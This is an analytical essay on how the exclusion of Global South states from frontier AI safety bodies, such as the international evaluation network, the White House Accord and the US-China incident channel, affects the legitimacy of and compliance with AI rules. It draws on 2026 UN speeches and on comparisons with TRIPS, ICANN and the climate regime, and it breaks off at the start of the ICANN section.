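# Effects of excluding Global South states from frontier AI safety institutions

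## The institutions that deal with frontier AI risk and who is outside them

A small group of governments and companies tests the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and writes the early rules for them. Most developing states have little or no part in that work. Governments set up the first national AI safety institutes around the time of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and several of the institutes formed an international network in November 2024. The United States and China agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents only in September 2026. These arrangements are not based on a treaty, so nobody can yet observe how states respond to burdensome requirements in an AI safety agreement that others wrote. Forecasts of how exclusion will affect the legitimacy of the rules, compliance, the spread of AI and the strength of risk controls therefore draw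 on older agreements about trade, the internet and the environment.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology and operate a computer, unlike a model trained for a single task such as reading X-rays. A model can leave the frontier within a year, when more capable models appear, while remaining as useful or as dangerous as before. Very few organisations build frontier models. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on global AI governance, that a handful of private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it.

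Most of the AI that governments in poorer countries use is not frontier AI. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, which do jobs such as scoring families for welfare services. A government that cares a great deal about AI going wrong may be thinking far more about these systems than about frontier models.

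The Global South means the developing states of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, though lists differ on whether to include China, Singapore and the Gulf states. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, which includes Singapore but not China. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, prefer "Global Majority", meaning countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have suffered socioeconomic marginalisation and whose people have been treated as racial minorities. They include China in this group but call it an exception to most of what they describe. Any count of an AI body's "Global South members" therefore depends on the definition used.

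A frontier AI safety institution is a body or standing arrangement that tests frontier AI, sets rules for it or shares warnings about it. This definition is broad because different bodies currently do the testing, rule-writing and warning. It includes a government laboratory with a few dozen staff, a one-page pact among companies and a communication line between two governments.

### Four kinds of exclusion

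A state can lack a seat at an institution, influence over its agenda, the means to take part, or access to models and test results. These problems often occur together, but not always, and they have different remedies.

The simplest form of exclusion is not being a member. India, Brazil and Nigeria do not belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), where government testing bodies compare their methods.

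Kenya is a member, but its seat may give it less influence over the agenda than the US has. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced the Network's first list of agreed practices in February 2026, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It wrote that the preliminary consensus reflected many of the ongoing efforts of its own testing centre, and that the centre takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Kenya has published no comparable claim. One item on the list calls for evaluators to test models across languages and cultures, a cause that African and Asian researchers press hard. Kenya may well have had some influence, then, but it is hard to tell from outside who put the item there.

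Capacity means having the staff, money, computing power and local AI testing profession needed to take part. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across their four regions over the past decade and found fewer than twenty. They found no full audits for Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. In the United Kingdom, a 2024 government study identified 524 firms selling AI assurance, meaning services that check whether AI systems work as their makers claim. The comparison is indirect, since it sets audits against firms and concerns ordinary deployed systems. Still, a country where nobody has audited a hospital algorithm is unlikely to have people ready to test a frontier model. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that a lack of funding is the root cause of the gap and that skills would develop if somebody paid for audits.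 Their organisation, Eticas, conducts such audits, so they know the subject unusually well but also have an interest in that conclusion.

The last of the four is access. The US federal government gets priority access to frontier models through a confidential process, under a voluntary framework it has not published. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocacy organisations, objects to this secrecy. A health or finance ministry in a country with no such arrangement is in a worse position than these American groups, because it can examine a model only once the public can buy it, and may be unable to do so even then.

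Seats are much easier to count than the other three, and nearly all the published statistics on participation are counts of seats or signatures.

### Testing: the national institutes and the Network

National AI safety institutes are government bodies that evaluate AI models. An evaluator first decides what question the test should answer, such as whether a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack. The evaluator then chooses or builds a set of tasks and tries to draw out the model's best performance by varying the instructions and supplying tools, which is called capability elicitation. After scoring the output, the evaluator checks the transcripts for errors, since a model may fail a task only because the test software broke, and reports the result with its uncertainty. Each step involves choices, so two institutes can get quite different results from the same model, which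 is the practical reason for having a network of institutes.

Chesterman traces the institutes to the Bletchley Park summit and notes that the two most prominent changed their names within two years. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI), and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre inside NIST mentioned above. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average institute's budget at 10 million dollars and its staff at a few dozen. They say the institutes cover only frontier models and their capabilities in biological and cyber risk, loss of control and election interference, and do not monitor systems already in use. They regard this narrow remit as a failing. In rich countries, which have other layers of scrutiny, it could equally be called a division of labour, but they point out that most poorer countries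 lack those layers.

Urvashi Aneja, the founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, predicted in February 2026 that few developing states were likely to found an institute soon. She was speaking at the launch of a civil-society alternative, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). The network, which has no governmental powers, joins research organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Its first projects include multilingual benchmarks and guidelines for public procurement.

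The intergovernmental Network dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. NIST describes them as "ten countries", which is inexact because one member is the European Union, to which France also belongs. The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's press release on the meeting, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to the group's "evolving priorities" and emphasises measurement, public trust and adoption. The new name dropped the word "safety" at about the time the term was becoming less popular with the US and UK governments.

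The Network produces guidance on method. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives the members' first joint list, which has eight areas of agreement and five unsettled questions. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their objectives before they start, report methods fully enough for others to repeat the test, and include estimates of uncertainty. They had not settled questions including how much evaluators should disclose and how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. By the time the members met again in Seoul, alongside the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they had completed a first best-practice document for third-party evaluators. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, elicitation, and running and tracking tests. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice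 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it builds on existing guidance, most notably a NIST document.

The guidance does not bind states or companies, and a government outside the Network can download and use it. Some of it would be at least as useful to a new institute in Accra or Dhaka as to one in Paris. For example, the French institute, in its contribution, advises evaluators with little money to ask first what decision a test will inform, and to begin with light tests before paying for deep ones.

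Canada's institute, writing for the same series, argues for as much transparency as possible except on sensitive material, namely data sets on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber hazards and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. The case for withholding this material is strong, since publishing it would help attackers. But a state that depends on public reports will then know less about the worst hazards than one whose officials can ask a colleague. The size of this disadvantage is uncertain because there is no public record of how much the ten members share privately.

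### Rules: the OECD, the G7 and the White House Accord

The oldest intergovernmental rules for AI come from groups of mostly wealthy states. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with 38 members, adopted a set of AI principles in 2019. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, which produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The OECD now collects reports from companies on how they apply the code. States outside the G7 can join a looser "Friends Group" to endorse these texts after they are written.

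Okolo and Raji argue that the principles of the OECD and a related body, the Global Partnership on AI, are gaining momentum without most Global Majority countries. The exceptions include Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico, which belong to the OECD, and India and Brazil, which belong to the Global Partnership. Almost no African countries belong to either.

American policy in 2026 has moved towards commitments that companies make to the US government. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document that provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight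 by independent boards. It refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start".

According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the voluntary standards that Trump and AI company CEOs signed include independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, and Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

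Six American companies and one government agreed on how to check models that people use almost everywhere. No other state signed the Accord. Norway and Japan are excluded just as Ghana is, so exclusion does not depend on a country's level of development. Every country would gain something from rigorous audits, but no foreign government has standing under the Accord to complain if the audits are weak.

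### Warnings: the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the leading AI industries, also talk to each other directly. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI and held another dialogue in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The two governments formalized these talks later that week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States. The arrangement includes a dialogue to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly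 identical, except that the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout.

The United States and China have not decided, or at least not published, what would go through the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had specified what kind of incident would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later gave more detail about the planned talks in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, where the two sides were to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported that the result Bessent announced after the leaders met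 there in November was an agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI.

Neither government's statement on the channel mentions any other state. An AI incident serious enough to use it, such as an AI agent breaking into banks or power grids, would probably affect other countries, which would learn of it when Washington or Beijing chose to tell them. Both Germany and Bangladesh would be in this position, although Germany's allies and intelligence services would shorten its wait. If China is counted as a developing country, one of the channel's two members is a Global South state, which complicates any simple account of the Global South's exclusion.

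### Counting the states outside

The most often quoted figure comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN's advisory body on AI, published in September 2024. The body counted which states were party to each of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN system. Seven states were party to all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, were party to none. Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher, gives the second number loosely as a hundred.

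The finding that 118 of the UN's 193 members had no part in any of the seven initiatives depends a good deal on which initiatives were chosen, though nothing suggests that the counting was wrong. Leaving out UN instruments raised that number, since nearly every government supports UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The choice also limited the number of states with a full score to seven at most, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers that only G7 members could join. The count also records only signatures, so it does not distinguish states that shaped a text from those that signed it at the end.

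The UN's figure is out of date because participation in the broadest forums has grown, and nobody appears to have repeated the count. In February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations signed the New Delhi AI summit declaration, which contained no concrete commitments (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026). In July, the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Membership of the bodies that test frontier models or receive early warnings has not grown at the same pace. The Network has the same ten members in 2026 that it listed in 2025.

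Sources disagree on how many of those ten are from the Global South. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, described Kenya as the only one, according to the Digital Watch summary of the New Delhi launch. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count two, Kenya and Singapore. (They also give the Network eleven members, where the official lists have ten.) The disagreement is about definitions. Galdon Clavell and Magaard define the Global South by region and include Southeast Asia, where Singapore is. Singapore also belongs to the G77, the UN's coalition of developing countries. A definition based on income would exclude it, since it is among the richest states in the world per head and has a well-funded AI safety institute.

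The count of one seems more informative about exclusion, because Singapore does not share the shortage of money and specialists that keeps most developing states out. On either count, the Network has one member from Africa and none from Latin America, South Asia, the Arab world or the Pacific islands.

### Why the line is not simply North against South

The institutions that control AI hardware have different members from the safety institutions. Pax Silica is a US-led group of states that cooperate on the AI supply chain (critical minerals, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, energy and data centres), so it affects who will be able to build and run advanced systems. *Pax Silica timeline* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed the group's declaration at its launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore,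 Australia and Israel. India, the Philippines, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had already joined when Norway became the fifteenth signatory, according to GovConExec's *Norway Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative*. In June 2026, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also listed Argentina, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan, and ITIF counted 25 signatories in August.

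These states joined Pax Silica for concrete reasons. The Philippines is to get a 4,000-acre automated manufacturing hub on Luzon, and India wants access to technology. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Pax Silica reverses the approach of the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation that Washington rescinded in May 2025, by offering "trusted partners" the full range of AI technology, so far without licensing requirements. Carnegie also points out that Washington is motivated by concern about India's dependence on Chinese technology and the UAE's dealings with China. States that both the US and China are courting have some bargaining power, whatever their income.

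In June 2026, 35 countries also signed a separate statement on AI under the Pax Silica name, committing to pro-growth policies over strict rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This fits the position the United States took at the New Delhi summit, where its delegation spoke of "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A developing state that signs the statement joins a large coalition on AI policy, but one that favours doing less of the work the safety institutes were set up to do.

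India therefore belongs to the supply group but not to the Network. Kenya is in the Network but does not appear on The National's list of Pax Silica members. Most African states belong to neither. A single scale from "included" to "excluded" would hide these differences, which matter for predicting what governments will do, because a government that wants chips will respond to different offers than one that wants a say in testing.

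The Global North side of the supposed divide is just as uneven. Thigo said at the New Delhi launch that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". This is close to right as a description of who decides what frontier models look like. Most members of the Network have no leading laboratory under their jurisdiction, and what their institutes can test depends largely on what American companies agree to show them.

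The remark goes too far if it suggests that Canada and Malawi are in the same position. Chesterman stresses that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. The European Union can make compliance with its AI Act a condition of selling to some 450 million people, and a company will usually comply rather than lose that revenue. The government of a small, poor country has no such leverage and is less likely to have specialists who could advise it on what to demand. Nearly all states lack influence over the laboratories, but those in the Global South are much more likely to have nothing to bargain with.

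### Three older regimes used as comparisons

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), in force since 1995, requires members of the World Trade Organization to protect patents, copyright and similar rights to a common minimum standard. It is useful here because many developing states accepted it under trade pressure from the richer states that led the drafting, and three decades of practice show how governments carry out rules adopted this way.

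The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, has coordinated the internet's domain names since 1998, and the US government supervised that work until 2016. As with frontier AI, the whole world relied on something that one state and a private organisation controlled, so other governments demanded a different forum.

The climate regime, made up of the UN framework convention of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, moved from binding emission targets for rich states alone to pledges that nearly every state sets for itself. Climate negotiators have long had to choose between covering many states and requiring a great deal of each, and the drafters of any AI safety agreement would have to make the same choice.

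## How exclusion affects the legitimacy of rules

No international police force can make a government test an AI model or switch one off. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd gives three reasons a government may follow an international rule: a stronger state threatens it, the rule suits it anyway, or it believes that the rule's makers had the right to make it. Rule-makers have good reason to care whether outsiders hold this belief, because it can secure compliance without their spending resources on threats or rewards each time. It is also the hardest motive to detect, because governments seldom explain why they comply.

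### What makes an institution legitimate

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two meanings of "legitimacy". An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, and sociological legitimacy if people widely believe that it does. An institution can have either kind without the other.

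Buchanan and Keohane argue that a legitimate global institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid serious injustice, do better than the feasible alternatives and act in line with its declared purposes. They do not require it to be a democracy itself, a standard no existing global body would meet. It should also give outsiders enough reliable information to judge whether it meets these criteria and to dispute its goals. On this view, an AI safety network with only ten members could be legitimate if outsiders could check its work. The American framework for early access to frontier models would have trouble meeting the information requirement however many states belonged to it, because it is unpublished.

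*The Legitimacy and Legitimation of International Organizations* (Jonas Tallberg and Michael Zürn, 2019) treats legitimacy sociologically, as an audience's belief that an institution uses its authority appropriately. It traces that belief to the institution's procedures, its performance and how much authority it has. The Network's guidance is voluntary, so few governments have reason to dispute its right to issue it. If the Network could keep a model off the market, many more would ask who had chosen its members. The lack of protest against the Network today is therefore weak evidence of how outsiders would treat a stronger body.

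Most discussions of the sources of legitimacy use terms from research on the European Union. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf named two sources, input (participation by the people a rule will bind) and output (success in solving their problems). Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added throughput, the quality of the process between them, such as whether officials explain their reasons, answer for mistakes and listen to outsiders. Strong output can make up for weak input, and the reverse. Schmidt argues that throughput differs because secrecy or bias can discredit an otherwise representative and effective institution, but good procedure cannot legitimize one that is neither.

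The UN and the Network have nearly opposite strengths. At a November 2026 summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres said that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because the whole world is represented there. He also admitted that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are not adequately equipped for the shift of power from states to companies (allAfrica, 2026). The Network has few members but several of the world's best testing laboratories.

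### From lack of voice to refusing a costly rule

The usual argument against exclusion is that a government with no voice in making a rule comes to doubt whose interests the rule serves, and is then less willing to accept it when it is expensive to follow. But exclusion does not always cause this doubt, and the doubt does not always make a government less willing to accept the rule.

Exclusion leads a state to doubt the legitimacy of rules only when it has reason to think its interests differ from those of the drafters. On some dangers, they hardly differ. Peru has as much reason as Britain to fear a pathogen designed with the help of AI, so it could sensibly let British specialists decide how to test for that danger. An excluded government may also trust a participating neighbour to speak for it, or may not care about the subject.

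Interests differ more over what counts as a safety problem. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution uses it. Deployment risks include a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of loans and a welfare system that allows no appeal. A model can pass every frontier test and still cause such harm. Orembo cites a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that machine translation had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Frontier evaluations rarely catch such errors because they seldom include the languages concerned.

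According to Orembo, the safety session at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 was about making national frameworks compatible, so the delegates did not discuss what safety should mean. Costa Rica's science minister told the meeting that concentrated AI infrastructure produces concentrated evidence about AI's risks. Exclusion could bias rules in this way without anyone intending it, because states write rules about the harms they have measured, and most states cannot measure these harms.

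Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, goes further and argues that the field has focused too much on speculative existential risks at the expense of present harms. Orembo calls the frontier risks legitimate and serious, and her position seems better supported. The two positions also have different consequences, because a government can accept incomplete rules while seeking to extend them, but has a reason to resist rules that serve somebody else's interests.

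Doubt about a rule matters only when the rule is burdensome and the government has a real choice. A state that doubts the motives behind a non-binding declaration may sign it anyway, and a state that depends on a foreign supplier may accept a burdensome rule that it considers unfair. Emrys Schoemaker describes this situation in The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), where governments with little capacity must pick a side among American, Chinese and UN models of AI governance and lend legitimacy to the one they choose. Their alignment makes the model look legitimate from abroad, but they may not believe in it. If a government's only motive is dependence, a better offer could change its position quickly.

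What excluded states can do about their doubts also depends on formal procedure. In a body that works by consensus, a few unconvinced governments can withhold approval, as they did in 2009, when the UN climate conference only "took note" of the Copenhagen Accord. Existing AI safety institutions have no such procedure, so a state outside the Network or the White House Accord cannot block anything and can only decline to cooperate later.

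Governments excluded from a safety body may still accept its rules if the body gets good results. A government that sees the body catching dangerous models and making its own banks and hospitals safer has less reason to suspect the body's motives. Even a suspicious government may accept a rule that plainly benefits it. But governments have to be able to see the results and share in them, which is difficult if the institute that ran the tests keeps the most important findings confidential.

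### Evidence from survey experiments

Researchers have tested parts of this argument through survey experiments with members of the public. They randomly assign respondents to read different descriptions of an institution or agreement, then compare average support for it. Because the assignment is random, a difference in support can be attributed to the description.

*Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey experiment in four countries in different regions of the world. The experiment varied how democratic, expert and fair the procedures and results of economic, security and climate bodies were. Both procedures and results affected people's confidence in the bodies. The range of qualities that mattered was widest for economic bodies, narrower for security bodies and narrowest for climate bodies. People might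 see a frontier AI institution as a security body that guards against attack or as an economic body that regulates a valuable industry, so it is unclear which of these findings would apply to it.

Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera (2022) come closer to the question of who decides. In *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations*, they asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between hypothetical versions of the UN. They found wide support for maintaining or increasing the UN's authority over its members, and for giving control to bodies that would represent every member's citizens more directly. This suggests that people in quite different countries were willing to combine strong international rules with broad representation, although they did not have to give anything up to say so.

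In *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) surveyed about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Support was higher for agreements that cost less, divided the cost by a familiar principle of fairness and included more countries. Participation here meant taking on obligations, so the last result is little evidence about the effect of helping to write them, though it is sometimes read as evidence for inclusion. All four countries were also rich and could expect a seat in negotiations.

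The best evidence against a large effect of voice comes from domestic politics. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) brought together many experiments on how people react to decisions by public authorities. Fair procedures increased acceptance, but whether people liked the outcome mattered far more. If governments behave the same way, a state's acceptance of an AI rule will depend far more on whether it gains from the rule than on whether it had a say in making it.

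Governments may well not react as survey respondents do. A foreign ministry weighs trade, loans, alliances and precedent, and has specialists who know how a text was negotiated, whereas a respondent spends a minute or two reading a paragraph about an organisation they may never have heard of. Citizens' views also reach policy by different routes in a democracy and in a one-party state, and sometimes not at all. None of the experiments concerned AI or tested how a particular country reacts when it learns that others have written a burdensome rule for it.

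*Explaining Elite Perceptions of Legitimacy in Global Governance* (Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg, 2021) reports a survey of about 600 leaders from politics and society in six countries, including Brazil, the Philippines and South Africa. Leaders who considered an international organisation democratic, effective and fair tended to have confidence in it. The direction of cause is uncertain, because leaders who already trust an organisation will probably judge its procedures more favourably.

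### What governments objected to at the UN in September 2026

The number of governments raising AI at the UN has risen steeply. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) cites Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the UN debate, as saying that 128 delegations raised AI at the UN's meetings in New York in September 2026, up from five four years earlier. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) cites different figures from the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, who counted 135 leaders in 2026 and three in 2017. Both counts include rich states and states with no complaint, so neither measures discontent with exclusion.

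Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July dialogue in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This cannot be literally true, given how many governments support UNESCO's recommendation. The claim makes more sense if it refers only to forums outside the UN.

The speeches are more informative than the counts because they show that some speakers objected to who makes the rules and others to the rules themselves. The table covers seven states, and "none" means only that the reported remarks include no such objection.

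| State | Objection to who decides | Objection to safety rules themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Barbados | Every state should be able to shape the rules | None |
| DR Congo | Developing states receive standards they had too little part in writing | None |
| South Africa | Africa should have a stake in the rules | None |
| Pakistan | A few companies or capitals should not decide for all | Only to limits on pace that a few control |
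| Nigeria | None on AI | Fear should not govern AI policy |
| India | Each country should choose its own models and uses | None, though it resists a single path |
| Argentina | None; the West should lead | Governments should not regulate in advance |

Barbados is the clearest case of a state that wants both a voice and strict rules, and it is evidence against the expectation that small developing states would weaken safety rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley told the General Assembly that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Two months later in Bridgetown, she agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and wanted this power written into the conditions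 of sale. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at the summit also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

DR Congo and South Africa demanded a share of the AI industry as well as a say in decisions about AI. Both governments linked AI to the minerals its hardware requires, and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, called for more of those minerals to be processed in Africa. A vote in a testing body would not meet that demand. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, similarly said that the Global South should not simply host data centres "while decisions about AI are made elsewhere" (IANS, *India backs sovereign AI models at UN*, 2026).

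Pakistan's position is the most useful for judging how much inclusion matters. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that guardrails and regulations were necessary and that humans must be able to limit the speed of AI's development. He took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but said, as Jahangir and Hendrix quote him, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports his reasoning that if a few states set the pace while restrictions hold the others back, existing gaps will widen and a safety agenda could turn into technological exclusion. Pakistan might therefore accept or reject the same limit depending on who sets it and whether it also binds the leading states. This position is what one would expect from the argument from legitimacy, but also from a government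 that simply wanted to catch up.

Nigeria objected to the tone of discussion about AI. Vice President Kashim Shettima, speaking on behalf of President Bola Tinubu, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," and compared AI to a knife that can serve an attacker or a surgeon. *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (Premium Times, 2026) contains no request for a role in AI safety bodies. Yet it demands at least two permanent African seats on the Security Council, on the ground that "The authority to speak for humanity carries an obligation to represent it." Nigeria holds that authority requires representation but did not apply this principle to AI in the address, perhaps because it wants investment more than oversight.

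India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them. He also warned that misuse could worsen bias, as IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) reports. His main concern was autonomy, which membership of a rule-making body might reduce. India has means of its own in this field, having founded an AI safety institute in January 2025, the first in the Global Majority by Okolo's account.

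Argentina objects to preventive regulation, not to exclusion. President Javier Milei promised not to regulate preventively and offered limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents. He also said that the West must lead AI development so that the technology fits "our" values, according to CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026). Giving Argentina a larger role in writing safety rules would probably weaken them.

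Seven prominent speeches can't represent the whole Global South, but they show that developing countries' complaints are not all about having a voice. Wider membership would directly address the complaints of Barbados, DR Congo and South Africa, and partly address Pakistan's. It would do much less for the other three.

### The case for inclusion and the reply to it

Adan argued for inviting more states before these speeches, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, an essay written for the research organisation GovAI shortly before the 2023 Bletchley summit. She first gives the reasons for small forums. Fewer and more similar states agree faster, and most of the risk comes from the few countries with leading laboratories. Rules made by a small group can also spread, as the EU's data protection law did. The global minimum tax grew from talks in the OECD and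 G20 to include more than 130 countries.

The tax example offers limited reassurance, because many governments can sign up to a rule and still look for another forum. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka declined to join the 2021 deal. In November 2023 a General Assembly committee voted 125 to 48 for a proposal from African states to begin work towards a separate UN tax convention.

Adan gives five reasons for inclusion. AI capabilities spread, so a regime will eventually need the cooperation of states that do not matter to it now, and a single country that fails to control tools for designing biological weapons could endanger everyone. States that take part early are more likely to stay committed, and can object to a framing before it becomes fixed. Exclusion leaves room for rival coalitions, such as one led by China. Developing countries have expertise that others lack, including experience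 of data labelling and of AI failures that are rarer in rich countries. Finally, it is wrong to exclude most of the world from decisions that will affect it deeply.

The moral argument does not depend on how governments respond. The argument about commitment needs evidence, and Adan's examples are not strong. She cites the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), two pacts led by rich states that she says seemingly faltered because exclusion caused mistrust. The investment talks collapsed in 1998 after France, a participant, withdrew. The European Parliament rejected ACTA in 2012 after protests in Europe. Secrecy and public opposition inside the rich countries contributed heavily to both failures, which supports Schmidt's warning about bad procedure more than a forecast about excluded states.

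Okolo and Raji set a higher standard for inclusion. They argue that Global Majority states should play a significant role in originating agreements, and that inviting them to the margins of a meeting or to sign a finished text does not count. This is a sound test of influence, but their own survey of AI agreements gives little sign that early involvement secures commitment. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI, yet no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay do adhere to the OECD's AI principles, although none of them is an OECD member. The most likely explanation is that the principles are voluntary, while the convention is legally binding. States may also need more time to sign a treaty, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

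A sceptic can add that a minister who demands a seat in New York pleases an audience at home, commits the government to nothing and may improve its position in a negotiation over money. Some of the demands do come with requests for resources, such as the Bridgetown participants' proposal for shared regional pools of AI chips, but such requests do not prove insincerity. Gill, citing the World Bank, said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. A government without such a team could hold a seat and still have little to contribute, which is why Orembo asks for African institutions that can produce their own safety evidence, perhaps one regional institute under the African Union.

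The more serious reply is that a small body could act first and earn acceptance later by preventing a disaster. Banking offers a partial precedent. The Basel Committee, founded in 1974 by central banks from a small group of rich countries, wrote capital rules that more than a hundred countries adopted without helping to write them, in large part because banks wanted to look sound to foreign lenders. Outsiders tolerated the narrow membership while the rules seemed to work. The committee admitted Brazil, China, India and South Africa only in 2009, after a financial crisis that its rules had not prevented.

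An AI safety body would find it harder to build such a record. When testers persuade a company to repair a model before release, the public sees nothing, and governments outside the arrangement have to take the testers' word for it. The body would also need to succeed before it had earned any trust. It could do so while a few laboratories in two countries build all the most dangerous systems, because it would hardly need other states' cooperation. But if those capabilities spread as Adan expects, the body will need help from excluded governments before it has results to show them.

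## ICANN: one government's oversight and the demand for another forum

Other governments objected to US supervision of ICANN for most of the period from 1998 to 2016 and took the issue to the United Nations, but they kept using the directory of internet names that ICANN runs. Their response shows how states deal with a technology they depend on but do not control, although the conditions that kept them using the directory are largely absent in AI.

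### What ICANN coordinates

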